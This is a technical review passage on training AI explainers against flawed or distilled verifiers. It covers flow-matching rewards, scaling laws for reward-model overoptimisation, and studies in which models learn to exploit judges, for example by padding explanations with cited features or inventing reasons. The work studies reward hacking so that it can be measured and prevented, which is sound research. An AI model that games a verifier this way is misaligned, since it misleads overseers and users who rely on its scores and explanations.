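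Three proxy models act as the judge, versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Each one reads the question and the explanation, followed by the start of a conclusion such as "Therefore, the correct answer is". The method records how likely the proxy is to continue with each possible decision. For the stick pair, a proxy might assign a probability of 0.90 to contradiction, 0.07 to neutral and 0.03 to entailment.

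A small network then learns to produce such ratings. It uses rectified flow, a technique best known from image generators, which turns random noise into a realistic output by moving along a nearly straight line. In training, the method draws a random starting point z₀, with one number for each decision, and pairs it with a proxy's ratings z₁. It then picks a time t between 0 and 1 and finds the point that far along the line:

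z_t = t z₁ + (1 − t) z₀

The network receives this point, the time, the question and the explanation, and has to predict the direction of the line, z₁ − z₀. If z₀ is (0.20, −0.50, 1.10) for the stick pair, the correct direction is (0.70, 0.57, −1.07).

To score a new explanation, the method starts from fresh noise and follows the network's predicted directions until t reaches 1. Different starting points can lead to different ratings, and Yang and colleagues intend this variation to model how readers differ. The reward is the average score of the true decision.

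The trainable part can be small because a frozen language model processes the text. One small network feeds the current point and time into the language model's last layer, where the attention mechanism relates them to the words of the question and explanation. Another converts that layer's output into a direction. This distilled verifier is unusual because none of the proxies is larger than the 8-billion-parameter explainer. Yang and colleagues wanted a better reward than the proxies' raw ratings, rather than a way to save the compute of running a large judge.

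### A reward for each sentence

Each sentence earns the change it makes to the probability of the true decision a:

reward for sentence k = p(a | first k sentences) − p(a | first k − 1 sentences)

Suppose the explanation of the stick pair is "The adult has a stick. Holding it takes a hand, so the adult is not empty-handed." If the first sentence raises the probability of "contradiction" from 0.55 to 0.60 and the second raises it to 0.90, they earn rewards of 0.05 and 0.30. These rewards show which sentence helped, and because they always add up to the total gain over the pair alone, here 0.35, they don't change which explanation scores best.

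This is another reason to hide the decision. If the explainer opened by naming the label, that sentence would get nearly all the reward, and the later sentences would get almost none, regardless of their content. In addition to the sentence rewards, the last token gets a reward of 1 if the predicted decision is correct. Leaving out the sentence rewards lowered accuracy by 1.2 to 3.1 points, but most of the method's advantage remained.

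The team first fine-tuned the explainer on explanations written by OpenAI's o1-mini, then trained it with PPO for two rounds. In each round, the explainer wrote new explanations, the proxies rated them, and the team trained the flow network on the rated explanations before using it to supply rewards. A third round added little.

### Tasks, baselines and readers

Yang and colleagues tested the method on a game, two sets of questions and a household-robot simulator. In the game, SMAC, the explainer reads four steps of a StarCraft II battle and has to explain one unit's latest move, which a separately trained agent chose. The questions came from MMLU (professional exams in medicine, law, accounting and psychology) and MathQA (word problems), where the "decision" is simply the correct answer. GPT-4o read each explanation and chose a decision, and the score is how often it chose the true one:

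| Training method | SMAC | MMLU | MathQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow rewards | 76.4% | 77.2% | 80.4% |
| Raw proxy ratings as rewards | 64.0% | 70.3% | 69.4% |
| Supervised training only | 58.2% | 68.9% | 66.7% |
| PPO with an ordinary reward model | 65.3% | 72.3% | 71.9% |
| DPO | 71.3% | 74.6% | 75.3% |
| KTO (learns from single good or bad examples) | 72.1% | 75.3% | 75.8% |
| ReFT (reinforcement learning on worked reasoning) | 72.2% | 74.3% | 76.3% |
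| o3-mini without fine-tuning | 45.5% | 70.7% | 73.9% |

Using the raw proxy ratings instead of the flow network lowered scores by 12.4 points on SMAC, 6.9 on MMLU and 11.0 on MathQA. In the AI2-THOR robot simulator, the method succeeded on 70.2% of tasks, compared with 67.7% for o3-mini. That test had only about 18 unseen tasks, so the 2.5-point gap is weak evidence that the method is better.

The comparison with the other training methods is less even than the table suggests. PPO, DPO and KTO learned from pairs of explanations by o1-mini, one arguing for the right decision and the other for a random wrong one. Such pairs teach a model to recognise an argument for the wrong decision, which is easier than recognising a bad argument for the right one. The flow-trained explainer's initial learning rate was also nearly seven times the PPO baseline's. Without its initial supervised training,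 the flow-trained explainer kept its lead on SMAC but fell behind KTO on MMLU and ReFT on MathQA.

The tables also lack a score for GPT-4o without an explanation. GPT-4o can answer many of these questions unaided, so the 80.4% on MathQA doesn't show how much the explanation helped.

Restating the decision explains little of the result. When the researchers masked every explicit mention of the decision in the explanations, accuracy fell by 2.1 points on SMAC, 1.8 on MMLU and 3.6 on MathQA, and the method stayed ahead of KTO and ReFT. The explainer still gave answers away at times. In one MathQA example, its working ends with "$200,000", one of the options, although it was prompted not to reveal its choice. A reader could work out that figure from the equation before it, which is probably why masking made so little difference.

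Human readers preferred the method by a wider margin than GPT-4o's scores would suggest. On MathQA, 45 people each looked at three questions with explanations from three methods, and chose the answer that each explanation seemed to support:

| Method | Readers chose the true answer | Voted most logical | Voted most useful for choosing an answer | Voted easiest to follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow rewards | 89.2% | 60% | 46% | 60% |
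| ReFT | 63.5% | 23% | 26% | 22% |
| DPO | 59.1% | 17% | 28% | 18% |

A gap of 25.7 points is too large to be due to chance, even with about 135 answers for each method. But the readers saw the question and could work on it themselves, and the reported results cover only maths, where a reader can check each step. In SMAC, a reader can't tell as easily why a unit moved north.

### The noise assumption behind the error bound

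Yang and colleagues offer a theorem to explain why the flow network beats the raw ratings. They assume that a proxy's rating equals the rating a person would give plus a random error. The error is Gaussian (bell-shaped) and centred on zero, with a spread of σ_r. The flow starts from Gaussian noise with a spread of σ. For A possible decisions, the theorem limits the distance between the flow's ratings and people's:

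distance ≤ ε + L √A |σ − σ_r|

The distance is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one distribution has to move to become the other. ε is the network's error in fitting the proxies' ratings, and L is how much the network can stretch differences between starting points, usually taken as about 1. Without a flow, the limit is ε + √A σ_r. The theorem therefore implies that a flow with σ equal to σ_r removes the proxies' error completely.

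The proof has a mistake, and a simple case shows that the result can't be right. The network learns to reproduce the proxies' noisy ratings, and if σ equals σ_r, its output is just that reproduction, noise included. The mistake is that the proof takes the distance between the noisy ratings and people's ratings to be zero, although the paper elsewhere gives it as √A σ_r. With the missing term restored, the limit is no better than the one without a flow.

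The experiments don't fit the theorem well either. Yang and colleagues set σ to 1 without measuring σ_r. When they varied σ² from 0.5 to 5, accuracy changed by only one to three points, though the theorem suggests that matching σ to σ_r should matter a great deal.

Even a correct theorem of this kind would not cover the errors that matter most in training, such as an invented bench that shifts all three proxies in the same direction. Randomly flipping 3% of the final rewards also did some damage, lowering MMLU accuracy from 77.2% to 74.3%.

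A simpler reason for the gain over the raw ratings may be that the flow network trained on these tasks and the proxies did not. When the team removed the layer that relates the ratings to the text, accuracy fell to 66.2% on SMAC, 72.1% on MMLU and 72.8% on MathQA, much closer to the results with raw ratings. The paper doesn't compare the flow network with an ordinary small model that reads the same text and learns the same ratings without a flow, which would be useful.

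### Learning only from the proxies' successes

The flow network trains only on cases where a proxy gave the true decision the highest rating. This filter keeps out ratings that favour the wrong decision, but it also means the network never trains on an example of a bad explanation getting a low score.

Yang and colleagues checked how the network handles such explanations anyway. They took the cases where the proxies had picked the wrong decision and had o1-mini sort the explanations into bad ones and good ones that a proxy had misread. After training, the network ranked the true decision first for about 80% of the misread explanations and only about 5% of the bad ones. This is a strong result, since the network had trained on neither kind, and it makes it unlikely that the network learns the answer to each question and ignores the explanation. In one example, an explanation for a law question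 stresses that an egg roll had been on a restaurant floor for a substantial time, and the right answer depends on that detail. A proxy gave that answer a probability of 7%, and the flow network scored it at 0.93.

But o1-mini sorted only the cases the proxies got wrong. Nobody checked for explanations that led a proxy to the right decision for a bad reason, such as the bench explanation or a useless explanation of a question the proxy could answer unaided. The filter lets all of these through, and the network learns to give them high scores.

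One of the paper's successful examples may be such a case. Before training, the explainer argued that a StarCraft unit would move east. After training, it correctly argued for north, and suggested better cover and a better line of sight as reasons. The explainer's input listed positions, health, weapon status and past moves, but not cover. The reward would be high even if the explainer had made these reasons up, because it depends on whether a reader picks "north". Yang and colleagues claim only that their explanations are behaviourally faithful, meaning that they lead to the same decisions as the agent's.

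Two checks would test much of what the filter does not. A judge could compare a few hundred high-scoring explanations with the question or game state and count the invented details. The developer could also pair questions with explanations written for other questions, and see whether the true decision's score falls to its level with no explanation.

### The two designs step by step

| Step | VERITAS | Flow-matching rewards |
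|---|---|---|
| Explainer's input | Question and retrieved documents, without the answer | Question or game history, without the decision |
| Judge | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters |
| What the judge rates | Whether the reasoning considers the documents | How likely each decision is, given the explanation |
| Verifier's training examples | Accepted and rejected cases | Only cases where the proxy favoured the true decision |
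| Verifier | Fine-tuned 14-billion-parameter model | Small networks attached to a frozen language model |
| Check on the verifier | Agreement with Claude, plus 100 cases labelled by one author | Proxy failures sorted by o1-mini |
| Reward | Mostly the correct answer, with 0.05 for groundedness | The true decision's score, sentence by sentence, plus 1 for a correct prediction |
| During training | Verifier stays fixed, and its reward starts late | Verifier retrains on new explanations each round |
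| Final measurement | Exact answers, and the verifier's own score | GPT-4o's choices, and 45 readers on MathQA |

A developer working on pairs like the stick example should borrow from both projects. Of the two judges, only Claude was asked to compare the reasoning with the evidence, so VERITAS is the better starting point for catching invented details. But the developer should make its question stricter by asking the judge whether the evidence supports every claim in the explanation.

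It is also worth retraining the verifier on the explainer's latest output, as the flow project does, because the VERITAS verifier became much less reliable on text from an unfamiliar agent. Hiding the label from the explainer is less useful here, because an explainer that can already label most pairs correctly risks little by stating its guess. The developer would still need a separate check for restatements.

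## How far training can push before true quality falls

A flawed verifier can still improve an explainer for a while. Early in training, most changes that raise the score also raise quality, such as no longer writing about penguins. Once the explainer has made those changes, it can raise its score mainly by exploiting the verifier's mistakes. Nobody knows whether the VERITAS agent reached that point, because only the verifier scored it. Other researchers have found where quality starts to fall by also measuring it with a better scorer that wasn't used in training.

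### A gold model and its copies

The standard measurement comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Human labels would have cost too much, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, instead. It produced 100,000 labels by comparing pairs of responses to general instructions. The researchers trained proxy models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on those labels, then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked both the proxy's score and the gold model's. Distillation uses the same arrangement, with the gold model as the judge and the proxy as the verifier.

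The gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. With d as the square root of the KL distance, two formulas fitted the gold score:

reinforcement learning: gold = d (a − b ln d)

best-of-n: gold = d (a − b d)

The score starts at 0 for the unoptimised model. The number a reflects how fast quality rises at first, and b how fast the benefit wears off. Gao and colleagues fitted a and b separately for each method. They chose the best-of-n formula from data with n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000. The reinforcement-learning formula probably fails very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

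### A worked curve

Suppose a = 1 and b = 0.3 for a reinforcement-learning run. Gao and colleagues found that the proxy score eventually grows roughly linearly with d, so the table gives it an illustrative slope of 1.

| d | KL distance (d²) | Gold reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 25 | 2.6 | 5.0 |
| 10.3 | 106 | 3.1 | 10.3 |
| 15 | 225 | 2.8 | 15.0 |
| 20 | 400 | 2.0 | 20.0 |
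| 28 | 786 | 0 | 28.0 |

The gold reward peaks where its slope, a − b − b ln d, is zero, at d = e^(a/b − 1), or 10.3 here. The reward at the peak is b times that distance, or 3.1. By d = e^(a/b), about 28, the gold reward has fallen back to its level before training. The proxy reward rises steadily throughout, so a developer who watched only the proxy would miss the decline.

With this formula, stopping too early loses less of the gain than stopping too late. Whatever a and b are, the model has 85% of the best possible gain at half the peak distance and 61% at twice the peak distance. Without a KL penalty, the KL divergence in these experiments grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. Distance here is the square root of the KL divergence, so the model reaches half the peak distance in about half the steps.

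Small changes in b matter a lot. Lowering it from 0.3 to 0.25 moves the peak from 10.3 to 20.1 and raises the best gold reward from 3.1 to 5.0.

With the same two numbers, the best-of-n formula would peak at d = 1.67, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 43 samples. This doesn't mean best-of-n is worse, because its actual fitted numbers are different. But reinforcement learning moves the model much further in KL distance for the same improvement, partly because it can change the model's wording in ways that affect neither score, so a KL limit that suits one method is no guide to the right limit for the other.

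### What moved the peak

Larger proxies could withstand more optimisation. Under reinforcement learning, the coefficient a stayed about the same for every proxy size, while b fell steadily as the proxy grew. More training data also helped, but proxies of every size were barely better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Using four times as much data raised the gold score substantially, but going over the same data four times did not raise it. A developer short of labels is therefore better off collecting more than training for longer on the ones they have.

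The gold score peaked at almost the same KL distance whether the model being trained had 1.2 billion or 6 billion parameters, though the larger model started out better and gained less. With only two sizes tested, this is weak evidence that a larger explainer could be trained equally far before its true quality fell.

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL distance but not the gold score, so its effect was much like stopping early. They warn that this result may depend on their settings, but a later experiment is consistent with it. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B against a 14-billion-parameter judge with penalty weights from 0 to 0.1. Scores from a stronger judge showed similar reward hacking at every weight. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking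 in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that some recent projects omit the penalty. A penalty can still keep a run from passing the point where the gold score peaks, but the developer has to know roughly where that point is.

DPO doesn't avoid the problem, even though it trains no separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) used DPO and two related methods to train models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to write summaries. They took GPT-4's preferences as the gold score, and the formula used for reinforcement learning fitted these results well too. Many runs peaked after only a quarter of one pass through the data, and the smallest model overoptimised almost immediately. How accurately a DPO-trained model ranked pairs of responses had little or no relation to how well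 it wrote.

All these curves measure quality by a model's scores. Gao and colleagues note that their setup leaves out any gap between the labels and what people want. For a distilled verifier, the equivalent curve would show when the judge's approval of the explainer's output starts to fall. If the judge tends to approve bench explanations, human approval could start falling earlier.

### How much optimisation the labels can support

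More labels should allow more optimisation, but Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived one from an idealised model. Each possible response has its own quality, drawn independently from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Any given prompt makes a fraction p of the responses relevant. If the proxy's training data contain M comparisons and the policy may move a KL distance of K, the average improvement obeys:

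gain ≤ σ √(2 × the smaller of K and ln(1 + 2pM))

The limit from K resembles best-of-n selection. Choosing the best of N responses gives a KL distance of at most ln N, and the best of N draws from a bell curve lies about σ√(2 ln N) above the average. The limit from M arises because M comparisons can cover at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt. The comparisons provide no information about other responses, so searching through more of those can't help. Aouad and colleagues therefore recommend letting K grow like ln(pM).

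Suppose p is 1%. With 30,000 comparisons, the recommended KL distance is ln 300, or about 5.7. With ten times as many comparisons, it is 8.0, and the ceiling on the gain rises by about 17%, from 3.6σ to 4.2σ. The fraction p is a simplification that a developer can't readily measure, so the ceiling's slow growth is more useful to know than the exact limits.

The proof explains why quality stops rising, but not quite why it falls. Its proxy is the best possible estimate of quality from the comparisons, and optimising it too far wastes effort but does no harm. Quality falls only if the proxy gives high scores to some responses without good evidence that they are better. Real proxies do this because they generalise from features such as length.

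To test the rule, the team had a 70-billion-parameter gold model label between 600 and 300,000 comparisons (M) and trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on them. They then measured the highest gold score that best-of-n could reach with up to 8,192 samples. This peak grew with √(ln M), as predicted, with an R² of 0.97 to 0.99 (1 is a perfect fit). Growth in proportion to M or √M fitted much worse. For the smallest proxy, plain ln M fitted about as well, so the results support slow growth more firmly than the exact formula.

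These fits describe the height of the peak, not the KL distance where it occurs. The team tested only selection and reweighting of fixed samples. Reinforcement learning uses KL distance much less efficiently, so ln(pM) would probably be far too strict a limit for a GRPO run.

### A weak and a strong verifier

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) studied overoptimisation in ordinary GRPO training. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model answered medical and science questions, and a verifier checked each answer against a list of items written for that question. The verifier was either GPT-4o-mini (weak) or GPT-OSS-120B (strong). A panel of three frontier models from different companies graded the same answers, but their grades were not used in training.

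Every 25 steps, the researchers took the items that the verifier had just started to accept and measured the share that all three panel members rejected, giving more weight to items worth more reward.

| Subject | Verifier | Items wrongly accepted before training | New acceptances that the whole panel rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Weak | 10.3% | 39%, rising to 65% |
| Medicine | Strong | 4.8% | 15% to 21%, with no upward trend |
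| Science | Weak | 19.8% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| Science | Strong | 5.5% | 19% to 28%, with no upward trend |

The third column shows mistakes as a share of all items. The false-positive rates are higher because they are calculated over bad items only. The last column is a cautious estimate, because a single vote from the panel was enough to clear an item.

The rising share doesn't by itself show that the model learned to exploit the verifier, because if a model makes its real improvements first, later acceptances will include more accidents anyway. But other results suggest a real loss of quality. The weak verifier's score kept climbing after the panel's had levelled off. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the model trained with the weak verifier peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the model trained with the strong verifier was still improving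 at the end. Each setting had only one training run, although models with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same pattern with the weak medical verifier.

However, the strong verifier did not guarantee better answers. The panel preferred the trained medical model's answers to the original model's on 85.8% of questions when it used the checklists, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% when it didn't. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate and much less concise. The checklists may well explain this difference, because about 90% of their weight was on things an answer should contain and only about 9% was on checking facts or avoiding faults.

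A judge's instructions for explanations could have the same imbalance. An explainer can satisfy "Gives a reason beyond the label" by writing more, whereas "Claims nothing that the sentences don't support" requires it to leave unsupported claims out. If the first rule counts for much more than the second, training will favour bench explanations even when the verifier applies both rules perfectly.

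### Whether the verifier or the gap sets the pace

A developer may want to reuse a verifier to train a stronger explainer. This would speed up reward hacking if the rate of hacking depends on the gap in ability between the two models, but not if it depends only on the verifier's ability.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) argue that hacking gets worse when the judge is weaker than the model it scores. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on maths problems, with the weaker Flash Lite as a fixed judge. Accuracy peaked at 72.6%, then fell while the judge's reward kept rising. When the reward was based on correct answers instead, accuracy reached 77.3%. An even weaker judge led to faster hacking. But weakening the judge also widens the gap between judge and model, so this comparison doesn't show whether the gap or the judge's own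 ability matters.

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, varied both models. Two small Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, trained on school maths problems against eight judges in 12 combinations. Each judge saw the problem and the solution, but not the correct answer. Before training, Wang measured each judge's AUC, the chance that it scores a random correct solution above a random wrong one. These are the results for the smaller model, which began with 33% accuracy:

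| Judge | AUC before training | False-positive rate, before and late in training | Accuracy after 150 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 1B | 0.76 | 43% to 99% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.74 | 45% to 99% | 9% |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 0.76 | 45% to 91% | 11% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 0.83 | 27% to 89% | 21% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.84 | 28% to 76% | 30% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.84 | 27% to 86% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.89 | 16% to 47% | 33% |

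Judges with a higher AUC were generally fooled less, with a rank correlation of −0.69 over all 12 combinations. Size alone did not predict this well, since the three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters had very different results. Even the best of them often accepted fluent mistakes. For example, one solution got every step right until it added 5, 8 and 28 and wrote 31 instead of 41.

Wang compared how quickly judges failed in two pairings, a 0.5-billion-parameter model with a 3-billion judge and a 1.5-billion model with a 7-billion judge. The first judge had the larger advantage over its model, so under the gap explanation it should have lasted at least as long as the second. It lost half of its ability to reject wrong answers after about 26 steps, while the second took about 90. Another comparison, also chosen in advance, gave a result in the same direction. Across all 12 combinations,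 though, the statistical analysis couldn't distinguish between the two explanations. Only one judge was smaller than the model it scored, and it solved the problems about as well as that model, so the study hardly tests the situation that worries Kenton and colleagues.

Other studies also suggest that the verifier matters more than the explainer's size. Gao and colleagues found nearly the same peak for two model sizes, and in the rubric study exploitation grew by about the same amount for three. Improving the verifier therefore seems likely to help more than keeping the explainer small. These results don't rule out a sudden change once the explainer is far more capable than its verifier.

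Wang's results also differ from Gao's curve in that accuracy did not clearly rise before it fell. The best average gain in any combination was 3.7 points, within the margin of error. When correct answers supplied the reward instead, the larger model gained 5.4 points, so at least for that model, the lack of a clear gain was due to the judges. The smaller model made no clear gain even with correct answers. If a verifier is poor enough, any amount of training with it may risk lowering true quality.

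### Training that tolerated many wrong rewards

Some experiments suggest the opposite. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B to write short Python programs and deliberately corrupted its rewards. The true reward was the share of unit tests a program passed. Each time a problem came up, they made a new random draw and, with probability p, reversed every test result for the whole group of attempts at it.

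When rewards were reversed for up to 20% of groups, the final model scored within one point of the 89.0% it reached with clean rewards. The loss was about two points at 30%, and performance dropped substantially at 40%. The test set had only 90 problems, and given the margin of error, the loss at 20% could be nearly three points.

The mathematics of GRPO explains much of it. Reversing all the rewards in a group turns each advantage A into −A, so the average advantage is:

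(1 − p) A + p (−A) = (1 − 2p) A

At p = 20%, the average update still points in the right direction but has 60% of its strength, and at p = 50% it is zero. This simple scaling ignores clipping and the separate penalties for badly formatted answers.

Noise did more damage when it changed the ranking within a group. Reversing the results of individual programs 10% of the time gave a best score of 86.4%, compared with 89.1% for reversing whole groups at the same rate. The 86.4% figure comes from only two runs.

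The same study also replaced the unit tests with language models that predicted whether each program would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter verifier, the best true score was 87.1%. With a 4-billion-parameter verifier, the true score peaked at 70.4%, then fell to 65.2% while the score the verifier gave went up. Each verifier was tested in only one run. Plesner and colleagues say that their artificial noise doesn't represent a verifier's persistent blind spots.

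Models also differ in how much reward noise they tolerate. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of verifier errors. In one of them, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on a maths benchmark with the rewards reversed on 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% without noise, but Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were reversed. Of the 46 studies that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, so results for other models could be worse.

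### Random errors cancel out, but learnable ones add up

These findings are compatible because they concern different kinds of error. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) calls an error random if its probability depends only on whether the response is truly good or bad. The probability of a systematic error depends on the input and what the response says, such as whether it contains a certain word.

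The verifier in the earlier example accepts 95% of good explanations and 10% of bad ones, so a good explanation earns an average reward of 0.95 and a bad one 0.10. The difference, 0.85, is one minus the sum of the false-positive rate (0.10) and the false-negative rate (0.05). If the errors are random, every bad explanation has the same 10% chance of acceptance. A false acceptance can still receive a large advantage in its group, but the next one rewards unrelated text, so the explainer has no pattern to learn from these errors. Good explanations always earn more on average.

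Suppose the verifier accepts every bench explanation and rejects all other bad ones, and that one bad explanation in ten is a bench explanation. Its false-positive rate is still 10%, and the average difference is still 0.85. But a bench explanation now gets a reward of 1.00, slightly more than a good one. Each false acceptance therefore pushes the explainer towards bench explanations, and the false-positive rate climbs towards 100%. In controlled tests by Egashira and colleagues, false acceptances that followed a learnable pattern like this stalled or ruined training, sometimes even when the initial error rate was low.

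Gao and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from theory. If the proxy's score is the true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, optimising the proxy always raises quality, but by less than it raises the score. If the noise had a quarter of the variance of the quality, 80% of any increase in score would be an increase in quality. The gold score fell in their experiments, so this kind of noise can't be the full explanation. They attribute the fall mainly to text unlike anything in the proxy's training data.

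Gupta and Joshi conclude from their review that the kind of verifier error determines whether training slows down or goes wrong, and the error rate determines how severe the effect is. Not every systematic error is dangerous. In one study they cover, incomplete tests passed some faulty programs, but the model didn't learn to write more of them, and its accuracy on new problems didn't fall.

A distilled verifier's errors are mostly consistent, which makes them riskier than random ones. Once trained, it normally gives the same text the same score every time, so its mistakes don't cancel out when the explainer repeats itself. Distillation can average out random variation in a judge's labels, but not its consistent biases. The research on noise is therefore more reassuring about the labels than about the verifier. When Aouad and colleagues added noise that changed a third of their labels, the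 best achievable quality still grew with the amount of data in much the same way. A developer can probably tolerate a judge whose labels are sometimes inconsistent, but a verifier that reliably accepts bench explanations is a bigger problem, even if it makes fewer mistakes overall.

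## Which verifier errors get exploited and how the explanations show it

A distilled verifier's mistakes are mostly consistent, but training exploits only some of them. To learn which ones, researchers need to know the true quality of every explanation the model writes during training. Nobody can compute that for a sentence about a stick, but *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) could compute it because it used decisions that a short program makes.

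### Decisions with computable reasons

An access-control policy decides whether software may carry out a request, such as sending an email. In this experiment, each request had ten features, including the tool, the user's role and whether the message contained personal data. An ordered list of rules allowed or blocked the request. Only 124,416 different requests were possible, so a program could check every one.

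Suppose the rules block every intern who tries to send passwords to a public website, whatever the other seven features are. Those three facts are enough to determine the decision. If no two of them are enough, the three form a minimal sufficient reason. A decision can have several such reasons, and the program listed them all.

The explainer was Qwen3-4B, after some supervised training on example explanations. It received the request, the policy and the decision, and had to explain the decision in two to four sentences. The decision was therefore its target label. Another program picked out the features that the explanation cited and calculated two numbers. Precision is the share of cited features that belong to any minimal reason, and recall is how much of one minimal reason the explanation covers, taking whichever reason it covers best. The true score combines them, with penalties for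 excessive length and for naming the wrong decision:

true score = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) − penalties

One explanation cited eight features, of which only three mattered. Its precision was 0.375 and its recall 1, so its true score was 0.55.

This score measures faithfulness to the policy, since the rules produced the decision. It doesn't show why the explainer gave a particular explanation.

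Arunkumar and colleagues then made flawed verifiers by breaking one part of this calculation at a time. They trained the explainer against each verifier for 150 steps, in groups of eight explanations. They also computed the exact score during training, but it didn't affect the training. The final test used 96 requests under four policies that the explainer hadn't trained on.

### Selection error and optimism

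A verifier's selection error is the probability that, given two explanations with different true scores, it scores the worse one higher. A tie counts as half an error. At 0.5, the verifier does no better than chance. Selection error matters in GRPO because the advantages depend on comparisons within a group.

A verifier is optimistic if its scores for explanations are above the true scores on average, and pessimistic if they are below. Optimism alone needn't do harm. A verifier that adds 0.2 to every true score still ranks every pair correctly and leaves the advantages unchanged.

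All the runs below started from a true score of 0.731. Where there are two final scores, they come from two runs.

| What supplied the reward | Selection error | Average overscoring | Final true score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact score | 0 | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Whether the cited features suffice for the decision | 0.209 | +0.185 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall without precision | 0.193 | +0.052 | 0.692 |
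| The stated decision only | 0.453 | +0.163 | 0.714 |
| Exact score with 5% of features misread | 0.080 | −0.027 | 0.821 |
| Exact score with 15% of features misread | 0.192 | −0.060 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Exact score with 30% of features misread | 0.351 | −0.117 | 0.641 |
| Exact score for a policy with one rule missing | 0.066 | −0.083 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Exact score with similar features merged | 0.036 | +0.020 | 0.844, 0.806 |
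| Exact score, with an LLM picking out the cited features | 0.090 | −0.067 | 0.865 |

### Padding, silence and noise

Training with the exact reward raised explanation quality to 0.871 on average, while training with the sufficiency check lowered it, even though the check gave the explanations high scores. In the run that ended at a true score of 0.667, the check scored the explanations at 0.940.

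An explanation passes the sufficiency check if the features it cites are enough to force the decision, so one that cites every feature always passes. In the two runs, the average number of cited features rose from 6.0 to 7.5 and from 5.1 to 8.6. With the exact reward, it ended just below four. The padded explanations had slightly fewer words than those at the start of training, so a length limit would not have excluded them. Rewarding recall without precision also led to padding.

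Unlike the bench explanation, padding can consist entirely of true facts. For the stick pair, an explainer could say that the person is an adult dressed in black before mentioning the stick. A judge that checks only whether the premise supports each claim would accept all of it.

The verifier that checked only the stated decision had the worst selection error but did little direct harm. The explainer already had the decision and repeated it, so every explanation in a group usually got full marks. In 137 of the 150 steps, the scores were all equal and provided no training signal. The final true score of 0.714 is within the margin of error of the starting score, so the main loss was the improvement that the exact reward would have brought.

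Noise gave the explainer a poor signal at every step. With a 15% chance of misreading each of the ten features, the verifier misread at least one feature in about 80% of explanations (1 − 0.85¹⁰). Quality fell below its starting level, about as far as it did with the sufficiency check, although the paper describes the effect as dilution. The noisy verifier's own scores were also low, so a developer would have known that something was wrong. With 30% noise, one explanation rambled through seven features, cited two different rules and contradicted itself about the decision.

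The verifiers with a missing rule or merged features often gave the wrong score but mostly ranked explanations correctly. Training with them worked nearly as well as training with the exact reward.

Arunkumar and colleagues fitted a simple formula to these results:

damage = β × selection error × share of steps with unequal scores

Damage is the average final score under the exact reward minus the final score under the flawed verifier. The multiplier β was 1.81 for optimistic verifiers and 0.77 for pessimistic ones. In the first sufficiency run, 54.7% of steps had unequal scores, so the formula gives 1.81 × 0.209 × 0.547, or 0.21. The actual damage was 0.20. The formula was less accurate for the decision-only verifier, giving 0.07 when the actual damage was 0.16.

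The difference in β probably arises because an optimistic verifier rewards bad explanations, which the explainer can learn to write. A pessimistic verifier mostly withholds reward from good explanations, which wastes training signal but doesn't give the explainer a higher-reward alternative to learn.

An average can hide overscoring of bad explanations, though. Suppose a verifier gives sound explanations 0.7 when they deserve 0.9, and gives bench explanations 0.9 when they deserve 0.3. If one test explanation in ten is a bench explanation, the verifier's scores are too low by 0.12 on average, but training would still favour bench explanations because they score higher. Calculating overscoring separately for each kind of bad explanation is therefore safer than relying on one overall figure.

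### What failed to replicate

The team repeated the experiment with different software, two model families and several training settings. In all ten new runs with the sufficiency check, the explainer ended with a lower true score than under the exact reward, and in seven the gap exceeded two standard errors. The number of cited features rose again. But the gap was only 0.017 to 0.096, compared with an average of 0.218 in the original runs.

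Nobody knows what causes this difference. Arunkumar and colleagues tested the number of trainable parameters, the numerical precision and longer training, and none of them explained it. One result suggests that a model needs some skill before it can exploit the verifier. Phi-3.5-mini lost 0.017 at first, which could be chance, but lost 0.087 when it had more supervised training beforehand.

The damage from noise shrank even more. With 15% of features misread, it was 0.018 and 0.012 in the new runs, compared with 0.193 and 0.223 in the original runs. Both values of β fell by more than two thirds. Optimistic verifiers still did more damage for a given selection error, but the ratio between the two β values could be anywhere from 1 to 10.5.

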